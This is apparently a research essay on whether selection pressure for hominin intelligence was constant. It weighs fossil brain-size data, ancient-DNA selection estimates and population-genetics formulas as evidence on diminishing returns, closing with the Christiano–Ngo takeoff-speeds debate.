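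The pressure for intelligence may not have fallen as much as the pressure for brain size. People might have needed less memory but a better ability to learn, or a talent for one craft instead of some skill in many. The models cannot settle this, because they represent intelligence as the capacity to store knowledge or acquire it from others.

The cultural drive hypothesis is incompatible with a steady selection pressure during the period when cultural drive was strongest. Selection for a brain that learns from others would have been weak or negative at first, increased as knowledge accumulated, and then fallen when brains became too much of a burden or when groups could store knowledge without larger brains. At least for skills such as finding food, the advantage of learning would have depended less on being better than others than it would in an arms race of deceit, unless everyone competed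 for the same limited supply, as in TribeSim.

Cumulative culture also makes tools, which are part of Yudkowsky's evidence, a poor measure of their makers' intelligence. Once each generation could start from the best techniques of the one before, tools could have improved faster and faster even if their makers were no more intelligent than their ancestors. Over about the last million years, brains grew by roughly half, while the longest toolmaking recipes went from seven steps to 18.

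## The last 100,000 years, where selection can be estimated from DNA

For about the last 10,000 years, researchers can use DNA from ancient skeletons to see which gene variants became more common, instead of inferring selection pressure from the growth of skulls. This period is only about 0.3% of the 3.2 million years that the skulls cover, and the largest study is limited to Europe and nearby regions. It is still the best period for checking directly whether the pressure was constant. Skulls from this period also matter, because many researchers think that brains had begun to shrink.

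### Whether human brains shrank

DeSilva, Traniello and colleagues (2021), in *When and Why Did Human Brains Decrease in Size?*, compiled the braincase volumes of 985 fossil apes, hominins and recent people from the last ten million years. They fitted a line to these volumes over time, allowing its slope to change at several dates. In the fitted line, brain growth sped up 2.1 million years ago, slowed somewhat 1.5 million years ago, and gave way to rapid shrinkage about 3,000 years ago. If brains have shrunk at the fitted rate since then, they have lost about 11% of their volume.

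DeSilva and colleagues rejected three explanations for the decrease in brain size because each involves a change that began too early to explain a decrease 3,000 years ago. Human bodies began to get smaller around 50,000 years ago, farming is older than 3,000 years, and the theory that people domesticated themselves by excluding aggressive individuals dates that process to at least 80,000 years ago. The researchers proposed instead that groups had begun to store knowledge and make decisions collectively, as ants do, so individuals needed less brain tissue.

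The date of the change, about 3,000 years ago, is the weakest part of the analysis. Villmoare and Grabowski (2022) pointed out that only 23 of the skulls date from between 5,000 and 1,000 years ago, and that these come from places as far apart as England, Mali and China. More than half of all the skulls are from the last century. Of those, 165 are from Australian hunter-gatherers, who never lived in the large farming societies that supposedly caused the change. When Villmoare and Grabowski limited the data to *Homo sapiens* and averaged brain size within each century, they found no bend near 3,000 years ago and no overall trend. They concluded that brain size had been stable for 300,000 years.

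But their averaging turns 578 recent skulls into one data point, with the same weight as a century represented by a single skull, as DeSilva and seven co-authors objected in *Human brains have shrunk* (2023). They dropped a disputed museum collection, added skulls from the critical period, and compared averages directly. The 136 *H. sapiens* skulls older than 11,700 years average 1,458 cm³, and the fall since then is 100 to 150 cm³, depending on which modern sample they use. They also listed 19 earlier studies that reported a fall, by 8.5% on average. They conceded that their first dataset leaned towards recent skulls, which may have made the fall look too recent, and that brains probably shrank at different times in different regions.

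Comparing two averages cannot show when the change happened, and it can mislead if the older skulls come from different places than the recent ones. Series from a single region avoid the second problem. *Selection for smaller brains in Holocene human evolution* (Hawks, 2011) reports one for European men that the anthropologist Maciej Henneberg compiled.

| Period in Europe | Average braincase volume of men (cm³) |
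|---|---|
| Mesolithic, before farming (35 skulls) | 1,567 |
| Neolithic and Copper Age (1,017 skulls) | 1,496 |
| Bronze and Iron Ages | 1,468 |
| Roman period | 1,452 |
| Early Middle Ages | 1,449 |
| Late Middle Ages | 1,418 |
| Since the Middle Ages | 1,391 |

The decline is gradual, without a sudden drop 3,000 years ago. But Henneberg estimated these volumes mostly by measuring the outside of the skull and correcting for average bone thickness. Hawks calculates that if the bone is 5 mm thinner, a skull of the same outer size has about 180 cm³ more volume inside, so even a small error in the correction could produce much of the trend. Skulls also did not shrink everywhere. In Nubia, in the Nile valley, they got slightly larger and then slightly smaller between 3,400 and 600 years ago.

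Brain size seems likely to have fallen by some amount in several parts of the world, because many researchers found a decline using different methods. The date of 3,000 years ago is much less certain, and so is the shared-knowledge explanation, which DeSilva and colleagues preferred largely because of that date. Both sides agree that *H. sapiens* brain size showed no trend between 300,000 years ago and the end of the last ice age, so the net selection pressure on brain size was probably close to zero during most of the last 100,000 years.

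### Smaller bodies or smaller brains

Brains could have shrunk merely because bodies did. Stringer, in *Why Have Our Brains Started to Shrink?*, thinks smaller bodies very likely explain some of the decrease in brain size, and Henneberg (1998) noted that brains and bodies shrank in parallel over about 30,000 years.

Hawks used the reasoning behind the multi-trait equation to test whether smaller bodies explain the smaller brains. Body weight and brain size have a correlation of about 0.29 among living people, from which Hawks calculated that each kilogram lost in average body weight should shrink the brain by 4.3 cm³. People lost less than 5 kg in the last 10,000 years, which predicts a fall of at most 22 cm³. The observed fall in Europe, China, southern Africa and Australia was 100 to 150 cm³, and a fall of 150 cm³ would have required a weight loss of 34 kg. Height doesn't explain the fall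 either, because Europeans stayed about equally tall over the last 4,000 to 6,000 years while their braincases lost about 100 cm³.

The calculation relies on correlations between measurements in living people, which may differ from the genetic correlations the equation requires. This probably matters little, because the gap between 22 and 100 is so wide. Hawks also considers chance an unlikely explanation, because farming populations were large and growing, and poor childhood nutrition unlikely, because the brain reaches 90% of its adult size very early. He concludes that people with smaller brains had more surviving children. They might have coped better with a low-protein diet, or a smaller brain with shorter connections might have worked just as well.

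DeSilva and colleagues stress that brains shrank fifty times as fast as they had grown, but this comparison exaggerates the difference because growth and shrinkage partly cancel out over long periods. According to the 2023 reply, brain size fell by one standard deviation in 10,000 years, or 0.0025 standard deviations per 25-year generation. Gingerich's smoothed series of fossil skulls gave a similar typical change of 0.003 per generation. If heritability was 0.4, parents' brains needed to be only 0.6 to 0.9 cm³ smaller than average to produce the fall.

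None of this shows what happened to intelligence. Hawks told the magazine Open that brain size could have fallen because of either stronger selection against large brains or weaker selection against small ones. He has argued that human brains became more efficient, and so probably cleverer, but he says there is not yet a consensus even that body size cannot explain the fall.

### Ten thousand years of ancient DNA

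In *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia*, Akbari, Perry and colleagues (2026) analysed DNA from 15,836 people who lived in Europe and the Near East during the last 18,000 years and from 6,438 living people. Two thirds of the ancient samples were newly sequenced.

A gene variant can become more common without any selection. If 60% of the gene copies among incoming farmers are of one variant, against 20% among the local hunter-gatherers, its frequency rises wherever the farmers settle. Akbari and colleagues therefore fitted an equation to each of 9.7 million variants:

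ln(p / (1 − p)) = α + s × t + g

Here p is the frequency of the variant in the population a person belonged to, α is a constant, and t is the date in units of two generations. The random effect g makes genetically similar people likely to have similar values of p, so it accounts for migration, mixing and chance. The selection coefficient s measures how consistently the variant rose or fell beyond what g explains. For example, a variant with s = 0.86% that starts at a frequency of 10% reaches about 33% after 10,000 years.

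They found 479 regions of the genome with a probability of selection above 99%. The median strength of selection in these regions, excluding one group of immune genes, is 0.86%. Even so, they attribute only about 2% of all changes in the frequency of gene variants to consistent selection.

Most mental traits depend on thousands of variants, each with an effect too small to detect in this way. The team therefore also calculated polygenic scores, which add up a person's variants, weighting each by how strongly it is associated with a trait in living people. They then measured how the average score changed over time, again allowing for ancestry.

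| Score based on present-day associations with | Change over 10,000 years, in standard deviations of today's scores |
|---|---|
| Household income | +1.12 |
| Intelligence-test results | +0.74 |
| Years of schooling | +0.63 |
| Schizophrenia | −0.74 |
| Body fat | −1.04 |
| Brain volume | No significant change |

The first three scores rose mostly before about 2,000 years ago, and their trend since then is close to zero. If the rise of 0.74 took 8,000 years, it averaged about 0.003 standard deviations per generation. So in this one region, the estimated selection pressure on these variants was clearly positive for several thousand years and then fell to nearly zero.

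Differences in ancestry can create a false trend. The score for height appeared to change with overwhelming statistical significance, but the change disappeared after correcting for ancestry. To check the scores for mental traits, Akbari and colleagues recalculated the schooling score using associations from East Asia, where ancestry varies in ways unrelated to its variation in Europe, and found the same rise. They also used studies that compare parents and children, which separate a variant's effect on its carrier from the effects of growing up with parents who have it. The rise persisted, but the statistical evidence was much weaker (p-values between 0.016 and 0.029), partly because these studies are small.

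The lack of a trend for brain volume is some evidence against Hawks's conclusion. If selection had reduced European brains by a standard deviation, variants associated with larger brains today should have become rarer. The score may be too imprecise to detect this, or the fall in skull size may have been smaller or less genetic than Hawks thinks. The result is also consistent with brain volume and other aspects of the mind having evolved separately, a possibility Yudkowsky left open.

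### Why the scores do not measure ancient intelligence

The polygenic score for intelligence predicts how people in modern societies do on intelligence tests, and it cannot show how clever people were 8,000 years ago.

The effects of a genetic variant depend on the environment. For example, a variant might improve a child's test results by helping them sit still in a classroom, but it would not have had that benefit in the Neolithic, when there were no schools. *Genetic effects on educational attainment in Hungary* explains that such effects probably differ between countries and eras. It found that the schooling score predicted education better among Hungarians who entered higher education after the fall of Communism, although the sample was too small to confirm the difference. If a few decades of political change might alter what the score predicts, the changes of the past ten thousand years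 surely could too.

The associations also reflect environment, because parents who stay in education longer may provide a richer home as well as passing on their genes. *Lottery, luck, or legacy*, a review of a book on genetics and inequality, notes that most participants in the underlying studies are of European ancestry and live in the United States or Europe, and that wealthier people are overrepresented. Estimates of how much of the variation in schooling is genetic range from 17% to over 40%, depending on the method and sample.

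Selection for health could also have raised the schooling, income and test scores. Akbari and colleagues report that the variants which raise these scores overlap heavily with those that lower the risk factors for type 2 diabetes. If selection favoured people who coped better with a farming diet, variants with both effects would have spread, and the test score would have risen even if intelligence had no effect on the number of surviving children. Selection on body weight can enlarge the brain in the same indirect way. Akbari and colleagues could not determine which ancient trait was under selection or separate the cognitive part of the schooling score from the rest.

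Finally, scores transfer poorly between populations. Most variants in a score have no effect themselves but serve as markers for a nearby variant that does, because people usually inherit the two together. Over many generations, the reshuffling of DNA breaks up such pairs, and populations with different histories have different pairs. A score calibrated on living Europeans is therefore less accurate in other populations, including ancient ones. Differences between two populations' average scores may reflect these errors or differences in environment, so they cannot be used to rank peoples by intelligence. *The Bell Curve Revisited*, a study of social outcomes in the United States, did not compare groups with ancestry from different continents because the method cannot do so without bias.

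The change within West Eurasia is better evidence because Akbari and colleagues compared people with partly shared ancestry and checked the trend in other ways. It supports the claim that there was selection pressure on a set of variants, but it is unknown whether those variants made anyone more intelligent in the Bronze Age.

### Selection against the same kind of variants today

In living populations, researchers can estimate selection by counting people's children instead of inferring it from the spread of variants. *Selection against variants in the genome associated with educational attainment* (Kong et al., 2017) found that Icelanders with higher genetic scores for schooling had children later and had fewer, even when compared with people who had the same amount of education. Among about 130,000 Icelanders born between 1910 and 1990, the average score fell by about 0.010 standard deviations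 per decade.

The Icelandic score fell more than ten times as fast as the schooling score rose in ancient West Eurasia, though the comparison is rough because the two studies used different scores. The total Icelandic decline was about 0.08 standard deviations, an eighth of the ancient rise.

In *Genetic evidence for natural selection in humans in the contemporary United States*, Beauchamp (2016) studied Americans of European ancestry born between 1931 and 1953 and found that those with higher genetic scores for schooling had fewer children. He estimated that selection was reducing education by about 1.5 months per generation, which is tiny compared with the increase in actual schooling over the same period, and warned against projecting the estimate beyond one generation.

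The direction of selection varies even within the twentieth century. *Natural selection on reproductive timing varies by education in twentieth-century Estonia* reviews data, including Nordic population registers, in which education was associated with having more children in one sex and fewer in the other. In the Wisconsin Longitudinal Study in the United States, better-educated men and women both had fewer children, but a genetic predisposition to education reduced the number of children only in men. Modern patterns depend on contraception, the age when people finish education, and the kinds of families they want. None of these worked the same way in the Bronze Age or among *Homo erectus*.

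### The claim of a hundredfold acceleration

Hawks, Wang and colleagues (2007), in *Recent acceleration of human adaptive evolution*, argued that natural selection as a whole had sped up enormously. When a useful variant spreads quickly, it carries a long stretch of neighbouring DNA with it. Later generations gradually break up that stretch, so its length gives a rough age. Hawks and colleagues looked for such stretches using 3.9 million variable positions in the genomes of living people and found that a great many were younger than 40,000 years. They calculated that if useful variants had always begun to spread at that rate, people today would carry nearly 100 times as many high-frequency stretches as they do.

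They attributed the acceleration to population growth, since more people means more new mutations for selection to act on. This would increase the supply of heritable variation rather than selection pressure in the strict sense. The finding also covers the whole genome, so selection for traits other than intelligence, such as disease resistance, could produce the entire effect.

Later work partly supports the claim. The Broad Institute's *Massive ancient-DNA study reveals natural selection has accelerated in recent human evolution* presents the results of Akbari and colleagues as evidence of acceleration. They found far more selection in recent human evolution than earlier studies of ancient DNA had. They also found that selection on immune and metabolic traits intensified in the Bronze Age, but they found no such increase for mental and psychiatric traits.

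But the ancient DNA cannot confirm the factor of 100, because it does not go back far enough to measure the earlier rate. It also fits poorly with the proposed mechanism, a larger supply of new mutations. About a third of the favoured variants are the original versions of genes, which existed before the competing mutation. Another third are mutations roughly ten times older than they would be if selection had favoured them at today's estimated strength from the start. At most, the remaining third look like new mutations that spread as soon as they appeared. So most of the selection acted on variants that people already carried.

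### The ages of variants linked to the brain

Some researchers have also used the estimated ages of genetic variants to date changes in the mind. Libedinsky and colleagues (2025), in *The emergence of genetic variants linked to brain and cognitive traits in human evolution*, combined a database of these ages with present-day studies of which traits the variants are associated with. Variants linked to the shape of the cortex were typically about 300,000 years old, and those linked to fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, were about 500,000 years old. The researchers concluded that recent variants helped shape human cognition.

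These ages are a poor guide to when selection for intelligence was strongest, because such studies cannot include variants that have spread to everyone or died out. In a population of 10,000 breeding individuals, a variant with no effect that eventually spreads to everyone takes on average about 40,000 generations, or a million years. One that gives its carriers 1% more offspring per copy takes only about 2,000 generations, or 50,000 years. A mutation that greatly improved hominin minds a million years ago would therefore have reached everyone long ago and be missing from the data. The variants that remain in the data would be mostly young even if selection pressure had been constant.

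Libedinsky and colleagues compared variants for different traits, all of which have passed through the same filter. The bias therefore does not fully explain why variants linked to the brain are younger than others, but selection against harmful mutations could. If mutations that affect the brain are more often harmful, selection removes them sooner, and those still present will tend to be recent. A mutation may also have existed long before selection began to favour it, as with the old variants in the West Eurasian data.

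### When the direction of selection changes

In the West Eurasian data, selection clearly reversed at several genes. One variant that greatly increases the risk of tuberculosis rose from almost 0% to about 9% between 9,000 and 3,000 years ago (s = +2.3%) and has since fallen to about 3% (s = −1.9%), probably because the pathogens people encountered had changed. Akbari and colleagues argue that changes in selection must have been common. If hundreds of variants had kept their present selection coefficients for tens of thousands of years, many would by now have reached everyone in one population and remained rare in another, but geneticists know of only a handful of such cases.

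Genetic variants associated with schooling and test results became more common until about 2,000 years ago, changed little in frequency afterwards, and became less common in at least some twentieth-century populations. So selection on them changed in strength and even in direction during the one period that researchers can measure. This counts against assuming by default that the pressure was constant in earlier periods, since hominins then also moved into new regions, changed their diet and caught new diseases.

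Reversals in selection every few thousand years would largely cancel out over millions of years, so they don't imply that the average pressure differed between the two long intervals in Yudkowsky's argument. His premise would fail only if the pressure had a trend, or swings that lasted hundreds of thousands of years, and 10,000 years of data cannot reveal either.

Selection pressure may also have varied more in the recent period than it did among hunter-gatherers, because farming, cities and, in the last century, effective contraception changed who had children and how many survived. Reich, the senior researcher on the West Eurasian project, told The Debrief that ancient DNA cannot be used to study the period from one to two million years ago, which he considers the most important in human evolution. He hopes instead to learn general principles from recent periods.

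## What a changing pressure does to the inference about returns

Yudkowsky's inference depends on how the average selection pressure between *Australopithecus* and *Homo erectus* compared with the average between *erectus* and *sapiens*. We cannot measure those averages from skulls, and ancient DNA does not go back far enough, but we can draw some predictions about them from the explanations of brain growth. The table compares the seven cases on the three questions from the first section.

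| Case | Course of the pressure | Evidence for it apart from brain growth | Does the advantage depend on outdoing rivals? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fossil skulls | Uneven, possibly stronger in later species | None, since the skulls are the record of growth | Unknown |
| Outwitting rivals | A steep rise, then a decline; or pulses | Weak: mixed comparisons among living primates | Mostly |
| Group size | Positive only while groups grow or relationships get harder | Weak: hominins moved stone over longer distances | Only if other people were the main danger |
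| Food, climate and energy | Pulses that fade as hominins solve each problem | Weak: more meat from about the time of *H. erectus*, but the dates for fire fit poorly | Mostly not |
| Mate choice | Short runaways, or a rise as language improves | None that anyone can date | Mostly |
| Learning from others | Weak or negative, then rising, then levelling off | Moderate: longer toolmaking recipes since about 600,000 years ago | Partly |
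| The last 10,000 years | Positive, then near zero, then negative in some populations | Estimates from DNA, but mostly for one region and for scores that may not reflect ancient intelligence | Unknown |

None of these cases gives much reason to expect a steady pressure. The closest is a food problem that got harder at an even rate. Several explanations could also be true at once, and selection from food might have weakened while selection from culture strengthened, keeping the total about level, but that would be a coincidence.

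Yudkowsky's argument still works if selection pressure varied, as long as the average pressure was the same in the intervals being compared. Suppose selection for intelligence acted only in pulses of equal strength. If the pulses filled a tenth of each interval, the average pressure was the same in both. If they filled a tenth of the earlier interval and a quarter of the later one, the average was 2.5 times as high in the later one. Rivalry, mate choice and culture suggest that pressure was higher later, because their feedback works better once hominins are already fairly clever. Food and climate suggest no particular direction.

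### Two intervals and an unknown pressure

Yudkowsky does not put a number on the change in pressure. The calculation below uses the intervals from his text, 3.2 million years and then 1.8 million, with different pressures chosen for illustration rather than taken from published estimates.

The returns to selection in an interval are the cognitive gain G divided by the accumulated pressure, which is the average pressure β times the length T. The later returns, as a multiple of the earlier ones, are therefore:

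(G₂ / G₁) × (T₁ / T₂) ÷ (β₂ / β₁)

If both intervals brought the same gain, the ratio of later returns to earlier returns is 1.78 divided by the rise in pressure. The fivefold rise from the first section leaves returns at 36% of their earlier level, and a tenfold rise leaves them at 18%. Yudkowsky considers a thousandfold increase since *H. erectus*. In that case, the last 1.8 million years would have contained as much selection as 1.8 billion years at the old strength, and returns would have fallen to about 0.2% of their earlier level.

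On these figures, returns could have fallen even if the pressure less than doubled. The skulls cannot rule out such a rise, since estimates of the pressure from the same skulls differ by a factor of more than a thousand. Models of brain growth also differ on whether the pressure rose or fell. In González-Forero and Gardner's model, the change of rule that produced human-sized brains more than doubled the value of a fourth unit of skill. If the average pressure rose as much, returns fell. In González-Forero's later version, total selection on skill weakened as brains grew, which would mean that returns rose.

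Equal gain is only an assumption. Braincases grew from about 450 cm³ to an average of 658 cm³ in the three Dmanisi skulls, and then to about 1,350 cm³ today. On a logarithmic scale, the later growth is 1.9 times the earlier growth. *Quantitative uniqueness of human brain evolution revealed through phylogenetic comparative analysis* (Miller and colleagues) also concludes that the exceptional size of the human brain evolved recently. Volume is a crude measure of cognition, though, so the ratio of cognitive gains could be quite different.

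The length of the earlier interval is uncertain too. Yudkowsky's figures imply that *Australopithecus* existed five million years ago, but *A synthesis of the theories and concepts of early human evolution* dates the genus to around four million. If the interval starts with the last ancestor we share with chimpanzees, it begins 7.4 million years ago, the date Miller and colleagues used. If there was hardly any selection for intelligence before *Homo*, the interval should start about 2.5 million years ago, when *Evolutionary lags in the primate brain size/body size relationship revisited* shows relative brain size starting to rise steeply.

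The next table shows how these choices affect the ratio of later returns to earlier returns. It dates *H. erectus* to 1.8 million years ago throughout.

| Start of the earlier interval (million years ago) | Equal gains, constant pressure | Equal gains, pressure 5 times as strong | Later gain 1.9 times as large, constant pressure | Later gain 1.9 times as large, pressure 5 times as strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
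| 7.4 | 3.13 | 0.63 | 5.94 | 1.19 |
| 5.0 | 1.78 | 0.36 | 3.38 | 0.68 |
| 4.0 | 1.22 | 0.24 | 2.32 | 0.46 |
| 2.5 | 0.39 | 0.08 | 0.74 | 0.15 |

Each value calculated for constant pressure is also the factor by which the pressure would have had to rise for returns to be flat. If the later gain was larger and the count starts four million years ago or earlier, the pressure would have had to rise two- to sixfold before returns started to diminish. In that case, Yudkowsky's conclusion still holds if the pressure rose modestly. But if selection for intelligence began only with *Homo*, returns fell even if the pressure never changed afterwards.

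Some of the gain may also have come from larger-brained species replacing smaller-brained ones. Ben‐Dor and Barkai cite Stephen Jay Gould and Niles Eldredge's view that individual hominin species hardly changed and that the larger-brained ones were more successful. Du and colleagues attributed 12% to 36% of the increase in brain size to the appearance and disappearance of species. If replacement supplied a third of the later gain and none of the earlier one, selection within populations produced only two thirds of the later gain, and every value in the table should be a third lower.

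### How weak a useful mutation can be

Yudkowsky's main reply is that population genetics leaves little room for falling returns. Most new mutations disappear by chance, even useful ones. If a mutation has an advantage s, its carriers have 1 + s times the average number of offspring, and its probability of spreading to the whole population (fixation) is about 2s. When fixation happens, it takes about 2 ln(N) / s generations in a population of N. In Yudkowsky's example, a mutation with an advantage of 3% takes 875 generations to spread through a population of 500,000. The table applies the same formulas to weaker mutations.

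| Advantage (s) | Chance of fixation | Generations needed | Years, at 25 per generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 6% | 875 | 22,000 |
| 1% | 2% | 2,600 | 66,000 |
| 0.3% | 0.6% | 8,700 | 219,000 |
| 0.03% | 0.06% | 87,000 | 2.2 million |

A mutation with an advantage of 0.03% would take longer to spread than the time since *H. erectus* appeared, and would probably die out before it spread. Yudkowsky concludes that if each improvement to the brain had brought a much smaller advantage than the one before, hominin evolution would nearly have stopped. He thinks the advantage could not have fallen far even if genetic change sped up a hundredfold, as Hawks and colleagues claimed. He also argues that three things cannot all be true: that humans are only a little cleverer than chimpanzees, that selection for intelligence was heavy, and that the benefit of successive mutations fell steeply.

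The formulas support him more strongly than he says. If useful mutations bring a tenth of their former advantage, a tenth as many of them spread and each contributes a tenth as much, so progress is a hundred times slower.

### Smaller gains that are worth more

However, s measures offspring, whereas Yudkowsky's question is about cognition. The advantage of a mutation that improves the mind can be written as s = c × b, where c is the ability it adds and b is the proportional increase in offspring per unit of ability. Strictly, b is the selection pressure on intelligence. Population genetics sets a minimum only for the product, so c can shrink if b grows.

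An invented example, with ability measured in points, shows how this could have happened in the two intervals.

| | Earlier interval | Later interval |
|---|---|---|
| Ability added by a useful mutation (c) | 1 point | 0.6 points |
| Extra offspring per point (b) | 1% | 5% |
| Advantage of the mutation (s) | 1% | 3% |
| Chance of fixation | 2% | 6% |
| Generations needed (population of 500,000) | 2,600 | 875 |
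| Average gain per useful mutation that arises | 0.020 points | 0.036 points |
| Length of the interval | 3.2 million years | 1.8 million years |

If useful mutations arise at the same rate in both intervals, the total gain is the same, because 0.020 × 3.2 and 0.036 × 1.8 are both about 0.064. But each mutation in the later interval improves the mind 40% less, and the gain per unit of pressure has fallen to 36% of its earlier value, as in the simple calculation for a fivefold increase. Evolution does not stall, because the later mutations spread three times as often and three times as fast.

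By the same formulas, rising pressure can hide only a limited decline in returns. With equal gains, the pressure must rise in proportion to the square of the fall in c. Halving c requires about seven times the pressure, and cutting it to a tenth requires almost 180 times. The record is therefore easy to reconcile with moderately diminishing returns but not with a collapse in returns, unless the supply of useful mutations also grew greatly.

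Yudkowsky's exception for runaway sexual selection must extend beyond courtship, because he also grants that competition between humans came to depend more on brains. If it did, each unit of ability brought more offspring than before.

Rivalry fits the exception well, because in the simulation by Gavrilets and Vose a small lead over rivals brought many more mates. Contests over food or allies could reward small differences in the same way. However, the reward for an extra strategy in that simulation soon leveled off, so this kind of rivalry could hide one large drop in c but not further ones.

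Culture can also raise b. In the earlier example of copying, the benefit of an extra cm³ of brain grew sixfold when the number of skills in circulation rose from 10 to 60. That increase in pressure would allow c to fall to 54% of its earlier value. Whether this counts against Yudkowsky depends on what he wants to learn from the record. Improving the brain would have become harder, which is evidence of diminishing returns, but each improvement would also have let people do more, because there was more to learn. A machine that starts with access to human knowledge might benefit in the same way, so part of the higher value could carry over to it, unlike an advantage that comes only from beating a rival.

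Brain tissue becoming easier to fuel has a similar effect. Suppose a mutation enlarges the brain, and its carriers have 0.5% more offspring because of better cognition but 0.4% fewer because of the extra energy the brain uses, so s is 0.1%. If richer food later reduces the loss to 0.1%, a mutation with a cognitive benefit of only 0.2% has the same chance of spreading. The second mutation could therefore add 60% less ability than the first with no rise in b.

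### Variants that people already carry

The fixation formulas describe a new mutation that starts with a single carrier. Selection can also act on variants that are already common, and can slightly shift the frequencies of thousands of them at the same time.

Suppose 10,000 variants, each with a frequency of 50%, contribute equally to the heritable differences in intelligence, and people one standard deviation above average on this heritable scale have 1% more children than average. Each copy of a favourable variant then adds about 0.014 standard deviations on this scale and increases the number of children by about 0.014%. A new mutation with an advantage that small would have about a 1 in 3,500 chance of spreading, and would take about 186,000 generations to do so. Under the breeder's equation, however, average intelligence rises by 0.01 standard deviations per generation, or one standard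 deviation in 100 generations. Each favourable variant only has to increase from 50% to about 50.35% in that time.

Most of the selection that Akbari and colleagues found in West Eurasia acted on existing variants, and there is no obvious reason earlier hominins would have been different.

New mutations still matter over hundreds of thousands of generations, because chance removes old variants and mutation has to replace them. In a population with an effective size of 10,000, chance mostly outweighs an advantage below roughly 0.005%. So selection does need a minimum advantage, as Yudkowsky argues, but that minimum is hundreds of times smaller than the 1% and 3% advantages in the examples. Selection on many variants also doesn't show that returns fell, only that the small benefit of each variant would not have stopped evolution.

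### Why no other species caught up

Yudkowsky argues that if returns had fallen, other species should nearly have caught up. For example, by the time hominins had gone from a simple form of language to complex grammar, chimpanzees should have acquired the simple form. He compares intelligence with poison. Millions of species are poisonous, and none has taken over by having far better poison than its nearest competitor.

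This prediction assumes that the other species are under similar pressure. Suppose lineages start with an ability of 1 and improve at a rate of P/y, where P is the pressure and y is the ability they have reached, so that improvement gets harder as ability grows. Ability after time t is then √(1 + 2Pt). When one lineage reaches 4, another under the same pressure has also reached 4, but one under a tenth of the pressure has reached only 1.6, and one under a hundredth only 1.07. Unequal pressure can therefore produce a large gap even though the leading lineage's improvement per unit of pressure fell to a quarter of its starting value.

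There are reasons to think the pressure was unequal. Copying may not have benefited other apes because none of them knew enough to be worth copying, and predators or hunger may have held back their social arms races. Direct evidence is scarce. *Endocranial volume is variable and heritable, but not related to fitness* reports on a free-ranging primate in which braincase volume is heritable but has no detectable link with lifespan or lifetime reproductive success. For the 177 females with data on reproductive success, the estimated selection gradient was 0.007 (standard error 0.007).

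The estimate is too imprecise to show that other primates lack selection on brain size, especially for males, since only 34 had data on reproductive success. We would expect such a lack if the pressure was special to hominins. But the average pressure implied by hominin skulls is too weak for a study of this size to detect, so the same long-run pressure could be acting on these animals unnoticed.

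Luck is another possible reason for the human lead. Yudkowsky discusses the idea that evolution had to pass several "hard steps", each so unlikely that most planets never complete them all. He compares this to lockpickers who have five hours to open five locks that usually take much longer. The few who succeed will have opened the locks at roughly even intervals, even if some locks are much harder than others. Hard steps should likewise be spread over the history of life, so he considers the few million years between *Australopithecus* and *sapiens* too short to contain one. If he is right, luck on that scale does not explain the gap, and the main remaining explanations are unequal selection pressure and returns that did not fall.

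The claim that nobody caught up also covers only species alive today. Neanderthals had brains about as large as ours, and in the analysis by Püschel and colleagues their brain size increased faster than that of any other hominin species. They were probably the sort of close competitor Yudkowsky expects under diminishing returns, but they could also have kept pace under constant returns, since they were closely related to us and lived in similar ways.

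The lack of a second intelligent species is therefore weak evidence about returns. Unequal pressure still leaves unexplained why only one lineage experienced strong selection for intelligence. A feedback that rarely starts would explain this, but nobody has shown which feedback it was.

### Brains that resemble a chimpanzee's

Yudkowsky notes that human brains look like enlarged chimpanzee brains, with a larger prefrontal cortex and probably many small adjustments. If selection on brains had become thousands of times stronger, we might expect a largely new organ.

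He explains why strong selection would not have produced one. Suppose variant B is useful only in individuals who also carry variant A, and variant C only in those who carry both. Selection cannot do much for B until A is common, or for C until both are. Stronger selection can spread each variant faster and act on more unrelated variants at once, but variants that depend on each other must still spread in sequence. Five million years is about 200,000 generations. If each variant had to spread completely before the next could start, that would be enough time for about 230 steps if each variant gave a 3% advantage, or 76 if each gave 1%.

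By this explanation, the resemblance is compatible with both weak and strong selection, so we can infer little from it about the pressure, and therefore little about returns. If a small change in design brought a large cognitive gain, the returns were high only if the change took little selection to achieve. Some of the gap between humans and chimpanzees also comes from accumulated knowledge rather than differences between brains.

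Enlarging the brain may also have been an easy improvement that is no longer available. Selection could act on many existing genetic variants at once, without waiting for a long sequence of mutations. Energy needs and difficult births eventually limit brain size, and further progress would then depend more on slow changes to the wiring. This is speculative, but it could have kept returns high for most of human evolution before they fell.

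### Christiano's change of target

In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) explains why hominins could have advanced quickly once selection began to favour technology and culture. The abilities that chimpanzees needed overlapped only partly with those that later made humans successful. Simple changes might have made chimpanzees much better at culture, but there would have been little selection for them.

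Christiano adds that natural selection does not favor skills for their benefits to distant descendants. It also acts mainly on individuals, who gain little from passing on their knowledge, even if their group benefits enormously. The traits it selects for can therefore improve gradually while other abilities change abruptly. He expects AI to improve more smoothly because developers will select for usefulness all along.

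In the terms used above, b for cultural abilities was close to zero and then rose, which contradicts the premise of a steady pressure. The rise also suggests that returns fell over time, although Christiano's argument does not depend on this. If evolution had left many simple improvements unused, the first gains after the change would have been easy, and returns would have fallen as the simple improvements ran out.

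Ngo's reply in *Continuing the takeoffs debate* splits the argument into two questions. He gave a probability of about 50% that simple changes would have made chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture, and about 30% that people will continually pursue all simple but powerful changes to AI. His main alternative is that culture was of little use until other abilities had improved. If each learner has a 90% chance of copying a skill correctly, the skill passes through ten people on average. At 95% it passes through 20, so a small gain in accuracy can make culture much more valuable. The pressure would still have changed, but because of how minds work and not because evolution had left simple, useful changes unselected.

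He also doubts that the difficulty of rewarding teachers or honest speakers kept culture from evolving. Chimpanzees and other animals help one another despite the same problem, and this help often starts among relatives. But he found it plausible that people could breed chimpanzees for useful cultural skills within a few thousand years, which supports Christiano's view.

In the comments on *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, one reader objected that evolution had selected for something other than culture, rather than selecting badly for culture. The reader compared this with someone who studies physics for years and then learns abstract algebra quickly when a problem requires it. That person's algebra improves suddenly, though algebra itself has not changed. Ngo thought the two descriptions of evolution were roughly equivalent. He proposed a thought experiment in which people breed monkeys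 for progress towards a technological civilisation. If Christiano is right, the monkeys should improve much more smoothly than our ancestors did. The reader thought they would, while Ngo leaned slightly towards thinking they would not.

Another commenter pointed out that some skills are much easier to copy than others. As copying became more accurate, a culture might therefore gain skills one after another, even if each skill spread suddenly once copying was good enough. Ngo accepted this as a good point. Gaining skills in this way would make the pressure rise gradually.

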